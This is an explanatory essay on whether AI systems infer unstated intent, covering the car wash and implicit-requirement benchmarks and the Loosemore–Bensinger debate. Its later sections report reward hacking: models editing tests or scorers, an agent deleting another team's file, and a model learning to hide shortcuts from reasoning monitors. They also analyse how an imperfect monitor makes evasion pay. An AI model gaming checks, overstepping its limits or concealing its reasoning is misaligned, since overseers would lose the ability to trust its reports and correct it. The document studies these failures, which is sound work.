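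Early language models were poor at this. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) collected tasks such as finding the best yoga class in "my city", and people marked which tasks were vague and which details were missing. The paper tested three models on ten of the tasks, which together lacked 24 important details. Llama-2 asked 23 questions, but only 7 were about those details. Mistral asked 8, of which 7 were useful, so it didn't ask about most of the missing details. GPT-4 did best, with 16 useful questions out of 24.

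They then trained a small model to ask better questions. More than 85% of the time, it correctly judged whether a task was vague, but 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so calling every task vague would have scored 88%. The trained model also recovered over 70% of the most important missing details, which is more impressive.

A more recent experiment had mixed results. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions like "Where is Lin Wei?" from someone who may really want to know whether she is free to talk. In its system, a language model estimates, from 0 to 1, how far the literal question falls short of what the person needs. The higher the estimate, the more facts the system may look up in a simulated town. In one example, an estimate of 0.6 allowed three lookups, and the system stopped after two because it had found that Lin Wei was busy. The system looks things up instead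 of asking the user, but it too has to decide whether more information is worth the effort of getting it.

On 100 such questions, the system covered slightly more of what people needed than a standard agent did. But the estimates were poor predictors of how much the lookups would help. The correlation was −0.33, and good estimates would have had a positive one. The model could often detect that something was missing, but not how much it mattered. Li and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, so stronger ones may judge this better.

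### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to make machines uncertain about their goals from the start. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of this, now usually called an assistance game. In the game, a person and a machine both try to achieve what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

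Suppose a travel assistant starts with a 50% chance that a new user cares most about price and a 50% chance that she cares most about speed. She then books a slow, cheap train. If 90% of travellers who care most about price would book that train, and 20% of those who care most about speed would, the probability that she cares most about price rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

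Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let the person stop it. Imagine that it is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of costing her 10. Its options are worth, on average:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- doing nothing: 0
- proposing the action, if she allows it only when it is good for her: 0.6 × 10 = 6

Proposing the action is worth 4 more than acting without asking, which is again *p* × *L*, a 40% chance of losing 10. A machine that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by asking, and would have no reason to listen if she objected. For instance, the robot that earned a reward for each box had no reason to respond to a shout about the vase. In an assistance game, the shout is evidence about what the person wants, so the robot has a reason to stop and change course.

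### People who approve without reading, and people who don't yet know

The figure of 6 holds only if the person pays attention. If she approves every proposal without reading it, proposing is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. If she reads half of them, it is worth 4. Inattention is common, and Lahiri describes developers who accept AI-written code with little or no review. Asking more often may make this worse, because people who keep approving harmless requests get into the habit of saying yes. When DWIM asked a question about spelling and the user did not answer, it normally proceeded as if she had said yes.

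Defenders of the fourth view can reply that this is a reason to ask fewer and better questions. A machine that asks only when a lot is at stake, and shows a short example instead of a page of code, is more likely to get a careful answer.

Mistakes that nobody notices are harder to deal with, because a machine that learns from corrections receives none and may treat the error as correct. If Excel had treated every date that geneticists left unchanged as approved, it would have become more likely to read SEPT2 as a day in September. Training on people's ratings has the same weakness, since raters choose the answer that looks better to them, and a model can improve its score with answers that look right but are wrong. An assistance game can allow for human error in principle, but only if the machine has a good account of how people make mistakes, which someone has to supply or the machine has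 to learn.

People also cannot answer questions about wishes they have not formed yet, as with the couple who rejected the warm white. A machine can help by offering choices, as Anthropic's model should when someone wants a word for happy. Qian and colleagues likewise attached suggested answers to each missing detail, partly to help users work out what they wanted. A language model can write ten versions of a letter in less time than a decorator needs to paint one test patch, so trying out options takes much less time than it used to.

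The options people are shown can also influence what they want. If the decorator shows the couple three whites, they will probably pick one of the three. A machine that learned from their choice would treat it as further evidence that they like white, and might never learn that they would have been happier with green.

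## Do current models supply what people leave unsaid?

Before a machine can learn one couple's taste in paint, it needs the everyday knowledge that nearly everyone takes for granted. The four views differ on how well language models use this knowledge. People who think machines lack common sense expect models to keep missing things any sensible person would notice, while those who think machines can learn what we mean expect such mistakes to be rare by now. A request that leaves out something obvious is therefore a good test, and one such request became famous in February 2026.

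### The car wash question

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes a question that a user of the social network Mastodon put to four chatbots and then posted. He told them that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

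Within days, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasons. On a single try, 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's models, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 never did, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were always wrong.

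Most of the wrong answers were about the short distance, saved fuel and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer on the first try, but for the strange reason that producing the food a walker needs pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later tries it gave the same argument but recommended walking each time.

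Some people objected that humans would fail too, so Rapidata, a company that collects people's answers to short questions, put the same choice to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive. That is better than 46 of the 53 models by the scores in Wunderlich's post, although Wunderlich gives the number as 48. More than a quarter of the people got it wrong, though they had only two buttons and little time to think. Rapidata's figures are a company's own data. Wunderlich's test ran on the systems of Opper, which sells access to AI models and tools for making their answers more reliable, so Opper has an interest in showing that models are unreliable.

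IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports several criticisms of the question. Some social media users called it unclear, and it doesn't specify where the car is. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models that failed were typically small ones, or ones with "thinking" switched off, which answer without working through the problem first. Wunderlich's results fit this only in part. Grok-4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning switched on and never with it off, but Sonar Reasoning Pro always failed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, always passed. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky said that models have since learned the answer from the web, so the question is no longer much use as a test.

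### Right answers from a habit of caution

Even before the answer spread, a model could get the question right without taking the car into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may answer "drive" simply because it tends to pick the more cautious option. Such a model gets full marks on a test made up only of questions like the original, but changing the errand exposes the habit. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that takes the car into account should recommend walking, while the cautious model will still recommend driving.

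Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. The two versions in a pair differ by a few words at most, but have opposite sensible answers. In one pair, they changed "couch" to "lamp", because a couch is too heavy to carry but anyone could carry a lamp. They kept a pair only if at least four out of five human raters agreed on the best answer to each version. Ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, then answered every question seven times.

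The researchers scored the models on selectivity, which measures how far an answer depends on the unstated constraint:

*S* = (rate of the cautious answer when the constraint applies) − (rate of the cautious answer when it does not)

GPT-5.4 gave the cautious answer 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters' selectivity was 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867. A model that always gave the cautious answer would score 1 − 1 = 0, as would one that chose by coin toss.

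| | Cautious answer when the constraint applies | Cautious answer when it does not | Selectivity (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a constraint that applied, which put it first of the ten models by the usual measure. It came fourth on selectivity because it also acted on constraints that weren't there. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because their own ratings decided which questions stayed in the test.

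All ten models applied constraints that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. They missed real constraints most often when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. When the cautious answer was right, the models gave it only 73% of the time on these questions, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether someone should walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the average model recommended driving 46% of the time. The original mistake was therefore not due only to the wording of one question, and models were still making it five months later.

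### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues also tested how models weigh distance against the need to bring the car. They used seven models whose weights anyone can download, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car alone determined the answer, a model would favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

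None of the seven models behaved like this. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 4,400 to 1. The odds were much lower for the car wash, but still favoured walking by about 130 to 1. As the distance grew, the preference for walking faded in much the same way for both trips. The model had switched to driving by 5 kilometres for coffee and by 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still have recommended walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

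This is what Li and colleagues mean when they write that the constraint shifts the decision without governing it. A short distance counts in favour of walking, the need for the car counts in favour of driving, and the model chooses whichever option has more weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the seven models to get the car wash question right, decided in the same way. It recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was only about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift was enough to reverse it. Its preference for driving to the car wash also grew with the distance, which would not have happened if the model had treated the need for the car as decisive.

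### The same question under different instructions

Developers usually put their own instructions before the user's text, and these can completely change the result. Jo works on InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it answered the car wash question correctly when ordinary chatbots did not. To find out why, in February 2026 Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the distance changed to 100 metres.

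With no added instructions, the model was never right. Telling it that the user was at home and had a Honda Civic in the driveway raised its accuracy to 30%. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised its accuracy to 85%, even without any facts about the car. With all the additions together, it was right every time. Under the four-step instructions, the answer depended on how the model first described the task. It was right all 17 times it wrote about getting the car to the car wash, and wrong all three times it wrote about getting the person there.

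In March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeated the test with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short four-step instructions now produced the right answer every time. But when Jo put the same four steps into InterviewMate's full instructions, which by then ran to more than 60 lines, the model was right 0% of the time with one user profile and 30% with another. Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In one case it told the user to walk and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

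Jo's experiments used one question and one company's models, and never included a version in which walking was right, so some of the improvement could have come from a habit of caution. Li and colleagues found that this can happen. On an earlier set of 500 questions, GPT-5.4 got 65.8% right every time, and 74.8% when told to list the necessary conditions before answering. On the paired questions, the same advice lowered its selectivity by 0.04, because it gave more cautious answers where caution wasn't needed. The researchers tried three kinds of advice on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations brought a clear improvement, also of about 0.04.

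### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A larger study from July 2026 contains cases like Jo's example of a model that gave the wrong advice and then explained why it was wrong. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. They surrounded each plan with numbers that invite a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and did not help with the plan.

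Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers. Some models noticed the problem and helped anyway, which GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. The researchers took such answers from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact without the task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

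Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the way a task is presented suppresses it. Their evidence is strongest for problems the models had already noticed, which is the least surprising case, because the researchers questioned the models again only about those. It is weaker for cases where a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. The scores also don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote and selected the questions to make a strong model fail.

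### Requests with hidden requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests requests that are closer to what people ask of an assistant than puzzles about slotted spoons. It uses 205 simulated situations on an iPhone, each with a simple request and some requirements that the user does not mention. In one, the user asks an agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent should switch the phone to mono, because stereo sound can differ between the two ears. The phone's sound balance also favours the right ear, which would leave one listener with very little sound. An agent can discover both facts by checking the settings.

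In these tests, from early 2026, GPT-5.2-pro did best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of the situations, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 38.5%. The agents could not ask the user anything, and many of their failures came from acting without looking around first. But Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a situation only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed. The test therefore left out requests that every model handled well, so the pass rate for everyday requests is probably much higher. GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of the individual requirements on average, so it often missed only part of what the user needed.

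However, even agents that do most other things well struggle with unstated needs. *TREK* (July 2026), a test of 15 travel-planning agents, reports that the strongest one had largely overcome the other kinds of failure but still failed to meet travellers' unstated needs in 54% of the tasks that involved them. For example, it might book a hotel that does not take pets for someone travelling with a dog.

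The clearest measurement comes from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which gave models 64 programming and research tasks with and without the full requirements. Each task had five requirements. In one, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that the first attempt has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent can find it in the records.

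All eight leading models completed fewer tasks when they had only the owner's request than when all five requirements were written down, with drops of between 53 and 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, Kimi K3 from 75.0% to 21.9%, and MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the best at working from the incomplete request, from 81.3% to 28.1%. Letting three of the models draw up a plan first did not help any of them complete more tasks.

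Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by smaller models, and found that most of the agents had mishandled available evidence. In 25 cases, an agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, a test the agent had run revealed the fault, but the agent never fixed it. Meeting these requirements takes expertise as well as common sense, and a human programmer might miss some of them too.

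### What nobody could have guessed

As the third view predicts, no listener could guess some of what people leave unsaid, so failing to supply it doesn't show that a model lacks common sense. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reported how well models could anticipate what real users wanted. The researchers drew on a collection of 4.8 million chatbot conversations and used people's follow-up messages to work out what the first reply had missed. Users revealed about three such expectations per conversation. The researchers then showed six models only the opening message and let each predict up to ten expectations. The best model anticipated about 40% of what users turned out to want.

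This figure probably makes models look worse than they are. The six models were GPT-4o and five small ones, all old by the time the study appeared. People who are happy with a reply have no reason to correct it, so follow-up messages come mostly after failures. Some users may also have learned what they wanted only by reading the reply, like the couple who rejected the warm white.

Liu and colleagues studied 100 records of real people working with coding agents to see which unstated requirements an agent could have worked out. In 56% of the records, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. By examining the project, an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. It could not have found the rest there, though it might have learned some of them by asking.

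Agents seldom ask about what people leave unsaid. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 computer tasks. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when everything was stated. When the researchers removed the restrictions, the agents finished just as many tasks but broke at least one of the missing rules about 95% of the time. That result is weak evidence about common sense, because the researchers scored agents against undisclosed rules. A sensible agent could still have asked what it was allowed to do. When something was missing or unclear, agents asked for clarification in only 9% to 11% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 27% with the fourth.

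### Common sense and mathematics

If lacking common sense means lacking everyday facts, these experiments count against the second view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could explain that the car has to be at the car wash, and models that helped with impossible plans could usually identify the flaws in those plans. But the models do not reliably give such facts due weight. They resemble Dennett's first robot, which pulled out the wagon even though it had stored the fact that the bomb was on it. The fourth view is right that models can learn much of what people take for granted, but it is too hopeful if it implies that they will use this knowledge when it matters.

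The weakness is striking because AI systems are now extremely good at mathematics. They had reached gold-medal level in competitions by 2025, as Li, Wang and colleagues mention, and they settled famous open problems in 2026. A person who could do that would remember to take the car, so people naturally expect the same of a machine.

One likely reason for the difference is that a mathematics problem states all the conditions that matter. Its answer is also often easy to check, which gives developers a dependable score to train on. A question about a car wash includes an irrelevant distance and omits the fact needed to answer it, and there may be nobody to mark the answer. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the first part of this explanation, since the same models did well on the same tasks once the requirements were written down. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that readiness to calculate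 can do harm, because adding numbers to a question made models less likely to notice that the plan was impossible.

More capable models generally did better in Wu and colleagues' study, so the weakness may shrink as models improve. But newer models did not always do better. In the iPhone test, GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9% of the situations, GPT-5.1 in 20.5% and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026, came out too late for these experiments and may do considerably better.

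## Does a system that understands an instruction act on it?

With more common sense, the home assistant that invented a burst pipe might only have told a more convincing lie. Teaching machines what people mean can therefore help only if the machines also act on what they learn. Researchers were arguing about whether they would long before there was a machine to test.

### Loosemore's objection and Bensinger's reply

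The argument began with stories about future machines far more intelligent than people. In one, programmers tell a machine to make everyone happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, even though they protest. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that this story contradicts itself because the machine is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it adopts a plan that would seem insane if a person suggested it.

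Loosemore reasoned that a machine this intelligent would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, for example because many of its concepts are vague and its design may contain mistakes. Its programmers' protests would be strong evidence of such a mistake. To carry on regardless, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt, but a machine that did so would have made the same error many times before and could never have become so intelligent. Loosemore also suggested "checking code" as a safeguard, to compare each plan with what the programmers say they intended.

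Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered an earlier version of this argument in his essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He accepted that a superintelligent machine would understand what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that they have to write its goal before then, while they understand their own values imperfectly and the machine is still too simple to help. Bensinger wrote that the programmers' imperfect understanding would keep determining what the machine does "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values" (quoted in Barnett, 2023, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*).

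MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this with people and natural selection. People who learn that sex is pleasant because it leads to reproduction do not give up contraception. They understand the process that made them without adopting its "purpose".

On this account, the machine does not have to believe it is infallible. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, agrees that such a belief would be crazy but denies that MIRI's researchers expect machines to have it. They expect the machine to listen to the protests and correctly conclude that people hate the drip. That conclusion would be a reason to stop only if the machine's goal made it one.

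The checking code might provide such a goal. Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Programmers could write "Do What I Mean" into the code, he added, "but then it is possible to mess up that code as well." Loosemore replied that a machine required to check its plans would have to check the rewiring plan too. This is a good answer if the check works as intended. In the discussion below another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore accepted a similar condition. Designers could build a machine with empathy, he wrote, "assuming the designers knew what empathy was, and knew how to design it."

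Bensinger conceded that code that made a machine pursue its programmers' true intentions would solve the problem. So the two men agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand people and that a correctly built one would be safe, but they disagreed about how hard it is to build one correctly.

Loosemore expected it to be fairly easy, partly because he had a different kind of machine in mind. He thought stories like the dopamine drip assumed a machine that reasons in logic from a single written goal. People, who were then the only generally intelligent systems, instead weigh many loose constraints at once, so one badly worded goal cannot override the rest. He was right that successful AI systems would not look like the machine in the story. Language models have billions of weights and contain no sentence that states their goal, but their developers still have to train them towards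 something.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

By 2023, people could argue about a real system, OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant instead of exactly what they typed. Barnett argued that this should make people more hopeful, because it was progress on what MIRI called the value identification problem. Solving that problem means producing a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards.

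A machine's understanding of what people value does not solve the problem of specifying a function that captures those values, because the machine could lie or stay silent. GPT-4, however, states its judgments in words that anyone can read. Barnett thought these judgments were approaching those of an average person, so a later model could serve as the function.

Barnett also collected evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In 2016 Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a talk the next year, Soares used the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at such a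 task.

His claim was narrower than many readers thought. He agreed that MIRI had never expected machines to fail to understand human values. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that value identification was completely solved. He also accepted that getting a machine to pursue the right function is a separate problem from finding that function.

MIRI's Bensinger also conceded, in a comment that Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, and that this changed some of their views. Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of human values matters for what a machine aims for, because a complicated target is easier to miss, and not for what the machine can predict. He later added this answer to his Outcome Pump essay. Another reply on MIRI's side was that a program could also ring a random telephone number and ask whoever answers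 what is good, but nobody would think this made powerful machines safe, because the machine would still need a reason to follow the advice.

Barnett seems to be right about the broom. A developer today can ask a language model whether flooding a room is a good way to fill a cauldron, and no longer has to list everything wrong with it. But the reply about the telephone is also right, because a model that can answer correctly might still flood the room, depending on its training.

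### How training separates understanding from behaviour

In training, developers can only reward proxies for good work, such as a rater's approval or a program that passes its tests. The proxy and good work usually go together, at least until someone starts optimising the proxy. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure".

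Suppose a model in training has to repair a faulty program, and its reward is 1 if the program then passes the tests. In some attempts it looks for the fault and fixes it, and the program passes half the time. In others it makes the program recognise the tests and print the expected answers, and the program passes 90% of the time. Training strengthens whatever led to reward, so it will favour the second method. The reward does not depend on whether the model can explain that the user wanted a working program. Better understanding can even help the model cheat, because a model that knows what a grader looks for can produce it.

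The obvious remedy is to penalise cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what happens if the monitor that detects violations is imperfect. With the numbers above, suppose the monitor catches 10% of violations and the penalty is 2. The average rewards are then:

- following the rules: 0.5
- breaking them: 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7

The model still gains by cheating. Either a penalty above 4 or a monitor that caught 30% of violations would remove that gain. But if the model learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls to 5%, the penalty has to exceed 8.

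Baum argues that training of this kind can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, rather than as evidence of what people want. He offers this as an explanation of why an AI system attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, against safety instructions it appeared to understand. He thinks extra training in good behaviour may not be enough, because a model that can tell such training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training. His analysis shows which behaviour earns more reward, but not that a given model will learn it. For example, a model that never tries to get around the rules during training will never be rewarded for doing so.

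### Choosing the highest score

Even without any cheating, a high score overstates quality if the scorer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose someone generates several answers to a question, scores them and keeps the best. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error:

*score* = *quality* + *error*

Quality and error both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and about two-thirds of its values between −1 and 1. Because the two have the same spread, half of a high score comes from quality and half from error, on average.

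The scores are √2 times as spread out as either part. The highest of 10 values from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of 10 scores averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18, and half of that is error. For 1,000 answers, the two averages rise to 3.24 and 4.58.

| Number of answers | Average top score | True quality of that answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
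| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will be more disappointed than someone who keeps the highest-scoring of 10, because the score overstates the answer's quality by more than twice as much. But she also gets a better answer, and with errors like these, the true quality of the answer she keeps goes on rising however many she generates.

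This stops being true if very large errors are more common. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size increases. In the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much thicker tails, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically around 460. The highest true quality among the 1,000 answers is still only about 3.2, so it hardly affects which one wins. The winner is almost always the answer with the largest error. Since the errors are independent of quality, its quality is on average close to 0, no better than an answer picked at random. As the number of answers grows, true quality therefore rises at first and then falls back. (If the chance of a large error shrinks exactly exponentially, quality levels off instead.)

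Whether a proxy has heavy-tailed errors depends on how it can fail. A tired rater may score an essay a little too high, but a scoring program with a bug can give a perfect score to an empty file. The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but a model in training can learn which kinds of answers the scorer overrates and produce more of them. This makes selection less reliable than in the table.

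### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal mathematical definition, according to the online article *Reward Hacking*. They compared policies, which are complete rules for how a system behaves. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which:

- A scores higher than B on the proxy, and
- A is worse than B by the true measure.

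"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a system can choose among all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable: those that rank all policies exactly as the true measure does, and those that are useless because either the proxy or the true measure rates all policies as equally good.

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and a bathroom. Its owner values each room at 1 point, but the proxy gives 2 points for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom.

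| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the bathroom every day | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen every day | 1 | 2 |
| Clean both every day | 2 | 3 |
| Clean only the kitchen, on 60% of days | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If the robot can only choose from the first four policies, the proxy is unhackable, because no change that raises the proxy lowers the true value. Adding the fifth policy makes it hackable, because that policy scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bathroom every day but gives the owner less. Once a system can mix its behaviour in any proportion, any difference in how the proxy and the true value weigh things means the proxy will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

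The theorem proves that a bad exchange exists, but not that training will find it or that it will do much harm. In the example, cleaning both rooms gets the most points on either measure, so a robot that maximised the proxy would do what its owner wanted. The proxy causes a problem only if something, such as a weak battery, prevents the robot from reaching that policy. Skalse and colleagues also found that unhackable proxies can exist when a system has only a limited set of policies, such as the first four here.

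### Models that cheat and know it is unwanted

The early examples of reward hacking came from programs that played games. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Such programs did not understand what a race was, so researchers could not use them to test whether understanding an instruction makes a system follow it. They can test this with language models.

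In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores on its tests. The models exploited faults in the scoring code or tampered with the task's set-up instead of solving the problem. METR ruled out the explanation that the models could not understand what users wanted, because they showed that they knew their behaviour went against users' intentions and rejected cheating when asked about it.

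This is close to what Bensinger's title describes, and it occurred in systems far short of superintelligence. It is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument, which concerns a machine with a fixed goal. A model's answer to a question about cheating and its behaviour during a task may be separate habits that training rewarded in different settings.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that people discovered most known cases of reward hacking after the fact, in leading systems that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. Researchers have therefore built tests that make cheating easy and let them count how often it happens. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that they could pass by copying the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. The researchers looked for cheating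 using extra hidden tests, a check for edited files and a language model as judge. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used longer tasks with more natural opportunities to take shortcuts. An agent could skip a step that verified its work, guess the answer from information found near the task, or alter a function that graded it. Among 13 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the lowest rate of taking such shortcuts was 0%, for one of Anthropic's Claude models.

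The most recent figures, from December 2026, are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security company. It reports how often agents from 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. So the test also covers overreach. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

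| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures are from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It adds that models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

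### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run, Google accidentally penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, because a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

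Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

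Training reduced the mentions of shortcuts, which were a proxy for the shortcuts themselves. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Both findings are from small-scale work, and the run was not part of training any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa present it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

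### Can developers train cheating away?

Optimists reply that reward hacking is a fault in training that developers can find and fix like any other. Models gain less from cheating if monitors catch more violations or tests are harder to fool. On this view, the rates were high in 2025 and 2026 because developers had not yet made a serious effort to prevent it.

The Gray Swan results support them. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they included some of the most capable models available. If understanding more only helped models cheat, the most capable models should have been among those that cheated most. The results also differ greatly between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the later Gemini 4 Neon, though these are different products and Google may have changed much more than their training against cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private,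 so developers could not have trained their models on them directly.

Low rates would matter beyond the tests. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

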